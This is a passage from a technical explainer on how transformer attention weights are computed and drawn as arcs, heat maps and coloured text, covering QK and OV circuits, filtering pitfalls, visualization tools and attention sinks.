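# Visualizing attention heads as arcs between tokens

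## What an attention head computes and what an arc shows

Attention visualization shows how a language model moves information between the words of a text. It applies to transformers, the neural network design that most large language models use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each copy information from some places in the text to others. For every pair of places, a head computes a number that sets how much it copies, and a visualization draws that number as an arc, thicker for larger numbers. Researchers use these drawings to guess what a head does. They can guess better if they know which step of the computation produces the number, because the drawing doesn't show the steps after it.

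### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which forms a single token together with a preceding space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. An arc can therefore connect two pieces of the same word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that links "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". A display that joined the pieces into whole words would hide both links.

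Each token has a position, counted from the left, and at each position the model keeps one vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry, and each layer then adds something to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for one position, which in the notation used here is

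$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at position $i$ on entering layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what that layer's attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) add. After the last layer the model converts the stream at position $i$ into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. The layers exchange information through it, but it does no processing of its own. A text of four tokens has four such channels. The MLP applies the same calculation to each channel separately, so its output at the third position depends only on the stream at the third position. The embedding and the final conversion into probabilities also work one position at a time. The attention heads are therefore the only parts of a standard transformer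 that carry information from one channel to another. A model with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues also analyze, can at best learn how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Any influence an earlier word has on a later prediction has to pass through a head, which is the main reason people draw attention heads.

### From two streams to one weight

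The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each works with vectors much shorter than the stream's. In the 2017 model, the stream's vectors had 512 numbers, and each of a layer's eight heads used vectors of 64 numbers. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head's vectors are usually between a tenth and a hundredth as long as the stream's.

For a given position $i$, one head does the following.

1. It multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$.
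2. It takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products) and divides by the square root of their length. This is the scaled score.
3. It replaces the score of every position after $i$ with minus infinity. This is the causal mask.
4. It applies the softmax to the scores: it raises $e$ to the power of each one and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Since $e$ to the minus infinity is 0, later positions get a weight of exactly 0.
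5. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.
6. It multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, which brings it back to the length of the stream, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

In symbols:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)} \quad (j \le i), \qquad h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

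Here $i$ is the query position, $j$ is the key position, and $m$ runs over all the positions that the mask allows. The length of the query and key vectors is $d$, the attention weight is $a_{ij}$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the stream at $i$. The table of weights $a_{ij}$ for one head on one text is its attention pattern. Vaswani and colleagues write the same calculation for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices. Their formula omits the mask and $W_O$, which the paper introduces separately.

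*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what a position offers, and the value as the content to pass on. These descriptions are useful metaphors, as are the words "attends" and "looks". The head computes a dot product of the query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so for vectors of 64 numbers its typical size is about 8. They suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax to extremes where training makes almost no progress. The model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once, and the mask prevents a head from reading the answer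 from the next position.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so information about order has to be added separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector for each position to the embeddings. Many later models instead use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). With either method, an attention weight can reflect the distance between tokens as well as their content.

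Modern models also normalize the stream before a head uses it, so $x_i$ in the formula is strictly a centred and rescaled copy, or in some models only a rescaled one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the scaling factor is treated as a constant, one can fold the rest of this step into the neighbouring matrices, which is why most analyses leave it out.

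### One row worked by hand

Take the text "Anna lost her keys", suppose that each word is one token, and let the last one be the query position. The numbers are invented. With vectors of length 64, say the dot products of the query at "keys" with the four keys are 16, 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The mask removes nothing, since no token follows "keys". Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. They make up one line of the attention pattern:

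| Query position | Anna | lost | her | keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

(The printed figures add up to 0.99 because of rounding.) The same line as four arcs, with arrowheads at the tokens that receive the attention:

```
Anna          lost          her           keys <--+
 ^             ^             ^             |      | 0.08
 |             |             +--- 0.08 ----+------+
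 |             +---------- 0.22 -----------+
 +================= 0.61 ==================+
```

One of the arcs is a loop, because a token can attend to itself. The full pattern has one row per token, and the causal mask makes the rows for earlier tokens shorter. "Anna", the first token, can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1 whatever the head has learned. The four rows give ten arcs in total.

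A score of 0 did not produce a weight of 0. The softmax depends on the differences between scores, and a lead of one point multiplies a weight by about 2.7 whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Only the mask produces a weight of exactly zero, so a faint arc may mean only that the softmax gives every unmasked token some weight. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing useful to it, and many trained heads put a large share on the first token whatever the text. Without scaling, the same dot products would have put more than 0.999 of the weight on "Anna", and the display would have had only one visible arc.

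The thickness of an arc also depends on the other scores in the row. Suppose the score for "her" rises from 0 to 2 and the other scores stay the same. The weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05. The arc to "Anna" loses a third of its thickness, although the match between "keys" and "Anna" has not changed. Kamath and colleagues, who developed a way to break a score down into the properties of the two tokens that produced it, describe this as a limit of their method. It accounts for the score at each position, but a full explanation of why a head attended to one position may also need the reasons it did not attend to the others.

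### The half of a head that an arc leaves out

The four learned matrices work in pairs. The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, and the path from an attended stream to the head's output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through theirs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^T, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit fixes where a head attends. The OV circuit fixes what the head writes once it attends there.

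Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that QK and OV circuits can be studied separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen, so that the QK circuits have no further effect. In their paper's simplified models, which have attention layers but no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and OV circuits carry all the information that moves between positions, along routes set by the recorded patterns.

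This separation leads to mistakes in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. A head may learn to attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep … in mind", and also to attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so attending to "keep" from either word raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This also makes the model more likely to produce "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call their examples slightly cherry-picked, but report that such errors are very common in the weights of these models. A drawing of this head would show a sensible arc from "in" to "keep", but not that the head also raises the probability of "bay" there.

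An arc shows only the attention weight $a_{ij}$, which the QK circuit produces. It doesn't show the effect of the OV circuit or the size of the value vector, so a thick arc can represent a very small contribution to the head's output.

Kamath and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where similar arcs have opposite meanings. They asked the model to answer yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow, and then to the statement that a banana is red. In the first prompt, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and fed a feature for plausible properties (a feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one recognizable property). In the second, a different set attended from "red" to "banana" and fed a feature for statements that do not fit together. When the researchers altered the colour that these heads received as input on the "yellow" prompt, the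 attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from yes to no. Both sets would be drawn as an arc from a colour word to "banana", and only their OV circuits show which arc leads towards "Yes" and which towards "No".

The attention pattern for a short sentence fits on a page. The OV circuit is harder to draw, partly because of its size. Elhage and colleagues point out that for a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of how each attended token changes the score of each possible next token has some 2.5 billion entries.

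The labels at the ends of an arc can also mislead. An arc joins two channels, and each printed token is only what entered its channel at the bottom. By the middle layers, earlier heads may have added a good deal from other channels. Luger and colleagues found a head that put a weight of 0.87 on an arc from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" with no apparent connection to it. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia into the channel at that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

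### Which way an arc runs

In a model with a causal mask, the later token attends and the earlier token receives the attention, so an arc starts at the query position on the right and ends at the key position on the left. Information moves from left to right, against the arrowheads in the drawing above. In the example, the head attends from "keys" to "Anna", copies information from the channel at "Anna" and adds it to the channel at "keys", leaving the channel at "Anna" unchanged.

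The literature uses conflicting terms for the two tokens an arc connects. Elhage and colleagues call the attended token the "source" and the attending one the "destination", because information moves from the first to the second. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, which presents a widely used drawing tool, Vig (2019) follows the direction of attention instead and calls the attending token the "source token". "Query position" and "key position" are safer terms because they mean the same thing everywhere.

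Not every transformer has a causal mask. The best-known exception is BERT, a model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next word, with 15% of the tokens chosen at random as targets. Because the model didn't have to predict the next word, each position could attend in both directions. They describe the smaller version of BERT as nearly identical in architecture to OpenAI's first GPT model apart from the masking. The only change in the formula is that the sums run over the whole text instead of stopping at $i$.

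Without a causal mask, as in BERT, "Anna lost her keys" gives sixteen arcs instead of ten, and "her" can attend forward to "keys", in which case information flows from right to left. Any two tokens are also joined by an arc in each direction. The two weights generally differ, because each direction uses a different query and key, and the softmax normalizes each query's scores separately. In a drawing of a GPT-type model, the query of an arc between two tokens is always the later one, but a drawing of BERT has to mark which end is attending. Vig's tool does this by printing the text twice, with the attending tokens in a left-hand column and the attended ones on the right.

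The 2017 translation model used both arrangements. Its encoder, which processed the source sentence, attended in both directions, and its decoder, which generated the translation, attended only backwards. Another set of heads took queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder, so their arcs connected words in the translation to words in the source sentence.

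## Drawing attention weights as arcs

Drawing a head's arcs takes four steps: extracting the weights from the model, laying out the tokens, choosing what a line's thickness, opacity and colour represent, and omitting lines that would clutter the picture. The last three steps can make the same weights appear to show a sharp pattern or almost none, so readers need to know the settings to judge a drawing.

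### Getting the weights out of the model

A model computes new attention weights for every text, and fast software discards them immediately. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models, offers several methods of computing attention, called backends. One of them, FlashAttention-2, splits the computation into small blocks and uses a chip's fast internal memory, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. It overwrites each block of weights after using it, so the full attention pattern is never in memory all at once. The "sdpa" backend, which calls a built-in PyTorch function, also returns only the weighted sum of the value vectors.

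A drawing needs the backend called "eager", which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication. It carries out the steps of the attention formula one after another, which is slower but leaves the whole table in memory. These lines load the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with the eager backend and pick out one head:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

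tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "gpt2", attn_implementation="eager")
inputs = tok("Anna lost her keys", return_tensors="pt")
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
A = out.attentions[5][0, 1]   # layer 5, first text, head 1
```

`A[i, j]` is the attention weight $a_{ij}$, with layers, heads and positions all counted from 0.

The library has handled requests for attention weights from fast backends in different ways. *Add support for sdpa*, the code change that brought the sdpa backend to BERT, notes that such a request triggers a warning and a switch to the eager code. But a user of the speech recognition model Whisper reported in *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, that the sdpa and FlashAttention code stopped with a message that the request was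 incompatible. It is safest to ask for eager when loading the model and then check that every row of the returned weights adds up to 1.

Research libraries can also supply the weights. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reads them through TransformerLens, which adds hooks to a model, points in the computation where other code can copy out intermediate values. The tool also collects each head's output and the part of it that comes from each attended token. These values are useful for checking a drawing of the weights, though not necessary for making one.

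### How many arcs there are

Under a causal mask, a text of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ arcs per head. The four tokens of "Anna lost her keys" therefore gave ten arcs, and 50 tokens, a sentence or two, give 1,275. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 50 tokens give 183,600 arcs across all 144 heads. A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,098,176 arcs for one head. Without a mask, each head has $n^2$ arcs, or 2,500 for 50 tokens.

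Memory can run out before screen space does. The library returns a square table that includes the masked zeros, so one head on 2,048 tokens produces about 4.2 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at four bytes each. All the heads in a 1,024-head model would take 17 gigabytes for one text of that length. For long texts, it makes sense to save only the heads under study.

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, tried drawing every weight and report that this "often produced overcrowded, inscrutable results". Their arrows connected patches of an image in ViT, a transformer for images that has no causal mask. The coarser of their two ViT models cuts an image into 49 patches and adds one special token, so the full drawing has 2,500 arrows per head. A 70-token text in a causal model has nearly as many arcs. The result probably carries over to text, though arcs between words in a row can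 tangle less than arrows between patches in a grid.

### Four layouts for the same weights

The two-column layout that Vig's tool uses is the oldest of the common layouts for transformers. It draws lines from the attending tokens to the attended ones. An arc diagram prints the text once, on a single line, and draws curves over it. A heat map shows the attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each query position, a column for each key position and a darker cell for a larger weight. The fourth layout prints the text as ordinary prose, colours each token by its largest weight, and draws or highlights connections only for the token under the mouse pointer.

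Three imaginary heads show how much the layout matters. One puts nearly all its weight on the previous token. Another spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far. The third has one strong link across 300 tokens, and the rest of its links are weak.

| Layout | Previous token | Even spread | One distant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | Parallel slanted lines | A mesh that covers the space between the columns | A steep line that runs off the screen |
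| Arcs over one line | A row of equal small humps | Nested arches that merge into a solid shape | One tall arch, with its ends on different screens |
| Heat map | A stripe just below the main diagonal | Shading that gets paler from row to row | One dark cell, easy to overlook |
| Coloured text | Nearly every token in strong colour | Colour that fades as the text goes on | One token in strong colour |

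The two-column layout works well for short texts. In an example from Vig, where the input to GPT-2 is "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", the slanted lines of a previous-token head are easy to see. Selecting a token hides all lines except its own and shades the tokens it attends to. But each token takes up a row on the screen, so even a paragraph requires scrolling.

Arcs over a single line of text show the distance between tokens, since the width of an arc is the number of tokens it spans. They also exaggerate that distance, because a semicircle over 20 tokens uses twenty times as much ink as an equally thick one over a single token, and readers notice it first. If each token takes 40 pixels, a semicircle over 300 tokens is 12,000 pixels wide and 6,000 high. Software can flatten the curve or wrap the text onto several lines, but then the height of an arc no longer indicates how many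 tokens it spans.

A heat map is the only one of these layouts in which no weight can cover another. Here is a previous-token head on the familiar four words, with `#` for a large weight and `.` for a small one:

```
                 key position
             Anna  lost  her  keys
query  Anna   #
       lost   #     .
       her    .     #     .
       keys   .     .     #    .
```

The regularity of the stripe is easier to check in the grid than in a bundle of lines, and a gap in it stands out. The words are harder to follow because the reader has to look from a cell to two labels. For long texts, the grid is also too large for the screen. If 2,048 tokens have to fit into 512 pixels along each side, each pixel covers a block of 16 cells, and a single weight of 1 among zeros averages out to 0.06. Colouring each pixel by the largest weight in its block keeps such a cell visible but makes scattered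 weights look denser than they are.

Anthropic's HeadVis, from Luger and colleagues, colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any key in the text. Hovering over a token shows which keys it attends to, and pressing "t" switches the colours to the largest weight each token receives. A reader can scan a long passage for the places where a head concentrates its attention, with no lines in the way. But the colour doesn't show direction or distance, so a head that always attends to the previous token looks the same as one in which every token attends to itself. Splitting attention also makes a token paler, so one that gives 0.45 to each of two names looks paler than one that gives 0.6 to a comma.

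Yeh and colleagues considered heat maps for sentences but chose two columns because these seemed more readable for longer sentences, though they report no test of this. Their evaluation consisted of interviews with seven experts, some before and some after they built the tool. For *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) asked three language researchers and seven crowdsourced participants to use their display freely and fill in a survey. One researcher called the central view rather complex, and two crowdsourced participants needed a while to understand the display. Neither evaluation measured how accurately people read arcs compared with a matrix, so the preference for lines in these papers is based on the designers' judgement.

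### Thickness, opacity and colour

In Vig's tool, line weight shows the attention weight and colour shows the head, so several heads of one layer can share a drawing. Yeh and colleagues show attention weight with opacity for sentences, and with both thickness and opacity for images. The comparison tool by DeRose and colleagues uses turquoise for the original BERT, purple for a version trained further on a particular task, and orange for what the two models have in common.

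Small attention weights can be hard to distinguish by line thickness because their lines would be less than a pixel wide. If a weight of 1 gets a line 10 pixels wide, a weight of 0.05 gets half a pixel. Software that draws every line at least one pixel wide gives weights of 0.01 and 0.1 the same thickness.

Opacity has no such limit, but it accumulates where lines overlap. Twenty overlapping lines, each with an opacity of 0.05, let through $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the background, so together they look like one line with an opacity of 0.64. A head that spreads its attention evenly can therefore appear to have a strong connection where its faint lines overlap. Selecting a single token is a quick way to check for this, because one token's lines overlap little except near the end they share.

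Plotting software often stretches the colour scale so that the largest weight in each picture gets the darkest shade. A head whose weights never exceed 0.1 then looks as sharply focused as one whose weights reach 0.9. Heads shown side by side need a common scale, preferably from 0 to 1.

Renormalization has a similar effect. AttentionViz lets the user hide individual tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose a row has weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the user hides the token with 0.90, the others become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This makes weak patterns behind a dominant token easier to find, which is the usual reason for hiding the first token. But a reader who doesn't know about the rescaling will think the head gave half its attention to a token that received 0.05.

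### Leaving out weak arcs

The simplest filter is a threshold, which hides every arc whose weight falls below it. The weights of a query add up to 1, so a threshold of $t$ leaves at most $1/t$ arcs per query, however long the text. For one head on 2,048 tokens, a threshold of 0.05 leaves at most 20 arcs per query and reduces the total from 2.1 million to fewer than 41,000. That is still far too many for one picture, but few enough for a display that draws one token's arcs at a time. The limit applies only to arcs that leave a query, so a single key can still receive an arc from every later token.

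A threshold removes diffuse attention completely. If a token spreads its weight evenly over 100 positions, each position gets 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 leaves that token with no arcs even though its weights add up to 1.

Hiding arcs below a threshold can also create a false pattern. In a head that always spreads its attention evenly, the query at position $i$ gives each key a weight of $1/i$. If arcs below 0.05 are hidden, the plot shows every arc from the first 20 queries and none from later ones, so the head appears to stop working after the twentieth token even though its behavior hasn't changed. A simple remedy is to print beside each query the share of its attention that the visible arcs account for.

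Another filter keeps a fixed number of arcs per token. AttentionViz, by Yeh and colleagues, draws lines over its scatter plots for only the top two weights of each token. For images, it offers a choice between each patch's single strongest connection and all connections above 0.1. Keeping a fixed number gives every token an arc, even when none of its weights stands out. If a token has 100 nearly equal weights, the top two may differ from the rest only in the third decimal place, but the drawing still presents them as the tokens it attends to. This error is harder to notice than a missing arc because the picture looks clean. It matters less if the thickness of the arcs still follows the weight.

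A third option is to draw each query's arcs from strongest to weakest until they cover, say, 90% of its attention. A query with concentrated attention then gets one or two arcs, while one with diffuse attention gets dozens. The drawing shows this difference but becomes crowded where attention is diffuse.

Tufanov and colleagues instead filter connections by their estimated contribution to the result. Their tool draws only the connections above a threshold, which the user can adjust to make the graph denser or sparser. For a selected head, it also shows maps of attention weights and contributions side by side. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, while each row of contributions adds up to the head's importance at that step, so a head that contributes little has a nearly empty row in the contribution map.

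### Logarithmic scales and averages

One can compress the range of thicknesses to keep weak arcs visible instead of removing them. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios between weights become equal differences in thickness. If the scale starts at 0.001, a weight of 1 gets the full thickness, 0.1 gets two thirds of it and 0.01 gets one third. In the "Anna lost her keys" example, this makes the arc from "keys" to "her" about two thirds as thick as the arc to "Anna", up from about a seventh.

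The logarithm has a direct connection to the scores behind the weights:

$$\ln a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \ln \sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The last term is the same for every key in the row, so on this scale the differences between a query's arcs are exactly the differences between its scaled scores. A logarithmic drawing is therefore useful for studying how the QK circuit scores tokens, including those that receive hardly any attention. It is a poor guide to where the attention goes, because the thicknesses of the arcs no longer add up as their weights do. The scale's starting point is also arbitrary. If the scale begins at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, a weight of 0.01 gets two thirds of the full thickness instead of one third, and the small weights that the softmax gives to every unmasked token can fill the picture.

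Averaging over heads reduces 144 patterns to one, or to one per layer, and can erase a pattern that only one head has. If one of a layer's 12 heads gives a name a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0, the average is 0.075, and a threshold of 0.1 removes the arc. Averaging can also produce a pattern that no head has. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average is an even split, and the drawing suggests a head that compares the two.

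DeRose and colleagues avoid the first problem by drawing a connection if any head in the layer exceeds the threshold. This keeps connections that only one head makes, but it weakens the limit on the number of arcs, since 12 heads can together produce up to 240 connections per query at a threshold of 0.05. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) use the average instead in *InTraVisTo*. Their tool draws bands whose width shows how much influence flows from layer to layer, and they added a filter for the strongest connections because complex attention patterns often made the diagram hard to read.

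Combining heads in one view can sometimes reveal a pattern that the separate heads don't show. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, gave BERT the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" with "escape" hidden. In one middle layer, the summed attention from the hidden word went mainly to "din", the object of the missing verb. Their tool searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the places where the heads' outputs were most similar to those for the hidden word. In 18 of the 50 best matches the attention again went to a direct object, although no single head in the layer had this pattern.

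The weights were a poor guide to which heads were responsible. When Hoover and colleagues selected the six heads with strong attention to "din", the search mostly returned objects of prepositions. A search using two heads, only one of which was among those six, came closer to the direct-object pattern, though it also picked up determiners such as "the". One search on one sentence doesn't support a general rule, but it is a reason to look at the separate heads before and after adding them up.

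The AttentionViz display can also average one head's attention over many sentences. Averaging makes patterns that depend on position easier to see, because they link the same positions in every sentence, but it obscures patterns that depend on particular words, which appear in different positions.

### The tools from 2017 to 2026

Before transformers, researchers drew attention in translation models as heat maps. Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, wrote the first display designed for a transformer's many parallel heads, as part of the Tensor2Tensor software. It showed the text in two columns and overlaid the attention of a layer's heads between them. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which adapts this display from the translation model to BERT and GPT-2 and adds two more views.

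One of the additions, the model view, shows a thumbnail for every head, with layers as rows and heads as columns. The thumbnails are too small to include words, but large enough to distinguish lines that fan out from lines that run parallel. BERT can take two sentences at once, and Vig identified the heads that connect them by the cross-hatched pattern in their thumbnails. The other addition, the neuron view, shows how a selected token's attention weights are computed, from left to right: the query vector, the key vectors, their element-by-element products, the sums of those products and the softmax. It helps users find the few vector components that produce a pattern.

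BertViz takes attention weights and tokens as input, so the user has to run the model separately. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it also handles translation models, with a menu to switch between attention within the source text, within the output and between the two. In May 2026, beam's activity page for the project, *jessevig/bertviz*, listed the last code change as eight months old and labelled the project stale. The head and model views need only the weights and tokens, so they should keep working with new models as long as the user can extract the weights.

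The next tools were designed to show more than one head on one text. Attention Flows arranges the layers of BERT as rings around the token whose final vector BERT uses for classification. The innermost ring holds the tokens that this token attends to in the last layer, the next ring holds the tokens that those attend to one layer earlier, and so on outwards. The user can select two words in different layers and see the connections between them. DeRose and colleagues treat several paths between two tokens as strong evidence of influence. That inference needs a further check, because the paths consist of attention weights, which don't show what the heads copy.

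AttentionViz replaces arcs in its main view with one scatter plot per head, which shows the query and key vectors of a whole collection of sentences as points. Two adjustments help place each query near the keys to which it gives high weights, without changing any attention weight. Adding the same vector $v$ to every key adds the same amount, $q \cdot v$, to every score of a query $q$. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the keys can be shifted to overlap the queries. Multiplying all queries by a number $c$ and dividing all keys by $c$ leaves each dot product unchanged, so Yeh and colleagues could choose the $c$ for which distance tends to track the dot product best.

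On a set of Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that the closest pairs always have the largest products. These figures describe the full 64-dimensional vectors, but the scatter plot projects them into two or three dimensions, and one interviewed expert asked how to know whether to trust the resulting shapes. Clicking a point opens its sentence in two columns, where a reader can compare the shape with the actual attention weights.

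The 2024 LM Transparency Tool again visualizes single texts, with the filtering by contribution described above. It works with GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 by default, and users can add any other model that TransformerLens supports by entering its name in a configuration file. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters and warn that larger ones, which need several machines, might not run.

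HeadVis, which Anthropic published in May 2026, combines several of these ideas. It opens with a scatter plot of heads, and the user chooses what the axes measure, such as the layer or a score for a known type of behaviour. Heads at the extremes are good candidates for a closer look. Selecting a head shows coloured passages from a large collection of texts, grouped by maximum weight, and lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average. For any pair of tokens, the full tool can also break down the attention score and the head's output into features.

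The public release contains the code that runs in the browser, but not the script that computes the weights in advance or the server that answers queries. Users have to write those two parts for their own model, following a specification in the release, and Luger and colleagues suggest having Claude do it. Unlike the internal version, the release doesn't let users type in a new text to see a head's attention on it, or rank all heads by the weight they give to a chosen pair of tokens. Online demonstrations let people browse all the heads of Google's small model Gemma 3 1B, or a selection from Claude 3.5 Haiku, without building the missing parts.

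## Arcs that run to the first token

In many heads of a modern language model, nearly every arc ends at the first token. In the two-column layout the lines converge on one corner, and in a heat map the first column is dark from top to bottom. The first token is often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no meaning of its own that the software puts in front of every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker.

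Researchers call such a position an attention sink, because it receives a large share of attention regardless of the text. Barbero and colleagues credit the term to Xiao and colleagues, and note that Vig had already described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention". Xiao's group wanted to run models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out, and that keeping just four of them solved the problem. The arcs to the first token therefore show real attention that the model relies on, although it carries almost no information about the text.

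### Where unused attention goes

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it attends somewhere even when no token has information useful to it. That attention does the least harm at a position whose value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Of the value vectors they plotted, the one at BOS is the shortest and the one at the apostrophe is the longest, so the head's output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and very small when it attends to BOS. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement.

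If the sum-to-one rule causes the sink, relaxing the rule should shrink it. A variant called Softmax-1 does this by adding 1 to the softmax's denominator. Take four tokens that all have a scaled score of −4. The ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, as it would for any four equal scores, but Softmax-1 gives each about 0.017, so the weights total only about 0.07. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, reports that this change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

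Rizwan and colleagues changed the training task instead. They trained a model of about a million parameters to look up a value planted among filler symbols. One version also had to predict the next symbol at every position, while the other only had to give the final answer. On texts of 96 tokens, the first version put 31.6% of its attention on the first token and the second put 4.9%. An even spread would give about 4.4%, since early tokens have few positions to attend to, so the second version had practically no sink. The 31.6% is an average of three training runs that ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, all well above every run of the second version. This fits the idea that sinks form when a model has to produce output at many positions where there is little useful information to attend to.

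### What makes the first token attractive

The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens cannot change its residual stream. If it is always BOS, its residual stream is the same for every text. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to, so it is a convenient place to store a constant.

In many models, an early MLP also adds very large values to a few coordinates of the residual stream at the first token, and sometimes at a few other tokens. These values, called massive activations, can be several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, the seventh layer's MLP adds them, the residual stream carries them through most of the network, and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them by adding large values of the opposite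 sign.

The normalization before each head turns these spikes into a nearly fixed vector. Suppose a stream of 4,096 numbers has two values of 1,000 and the rest are around 1. Dividing by the root mean square leaves the two large values at about 45 and reduces the others to about 0.05. Small differences between texts almost disappear, so the head computes nearly the same key and value every time. Sun and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters of the model.

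*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token gets its high score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens, even though its stream vector is huge. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the values in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median length of the sink's value vector was between 5% and 30% of a typical value's length in the same head.

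Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing how their models normalize the residual stream, and the sinks remained.

### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, give the most detailed account for a single model, the small version of GPT-2. Its heads add a learned constant vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. With that term written out, the dot product in the score becomes

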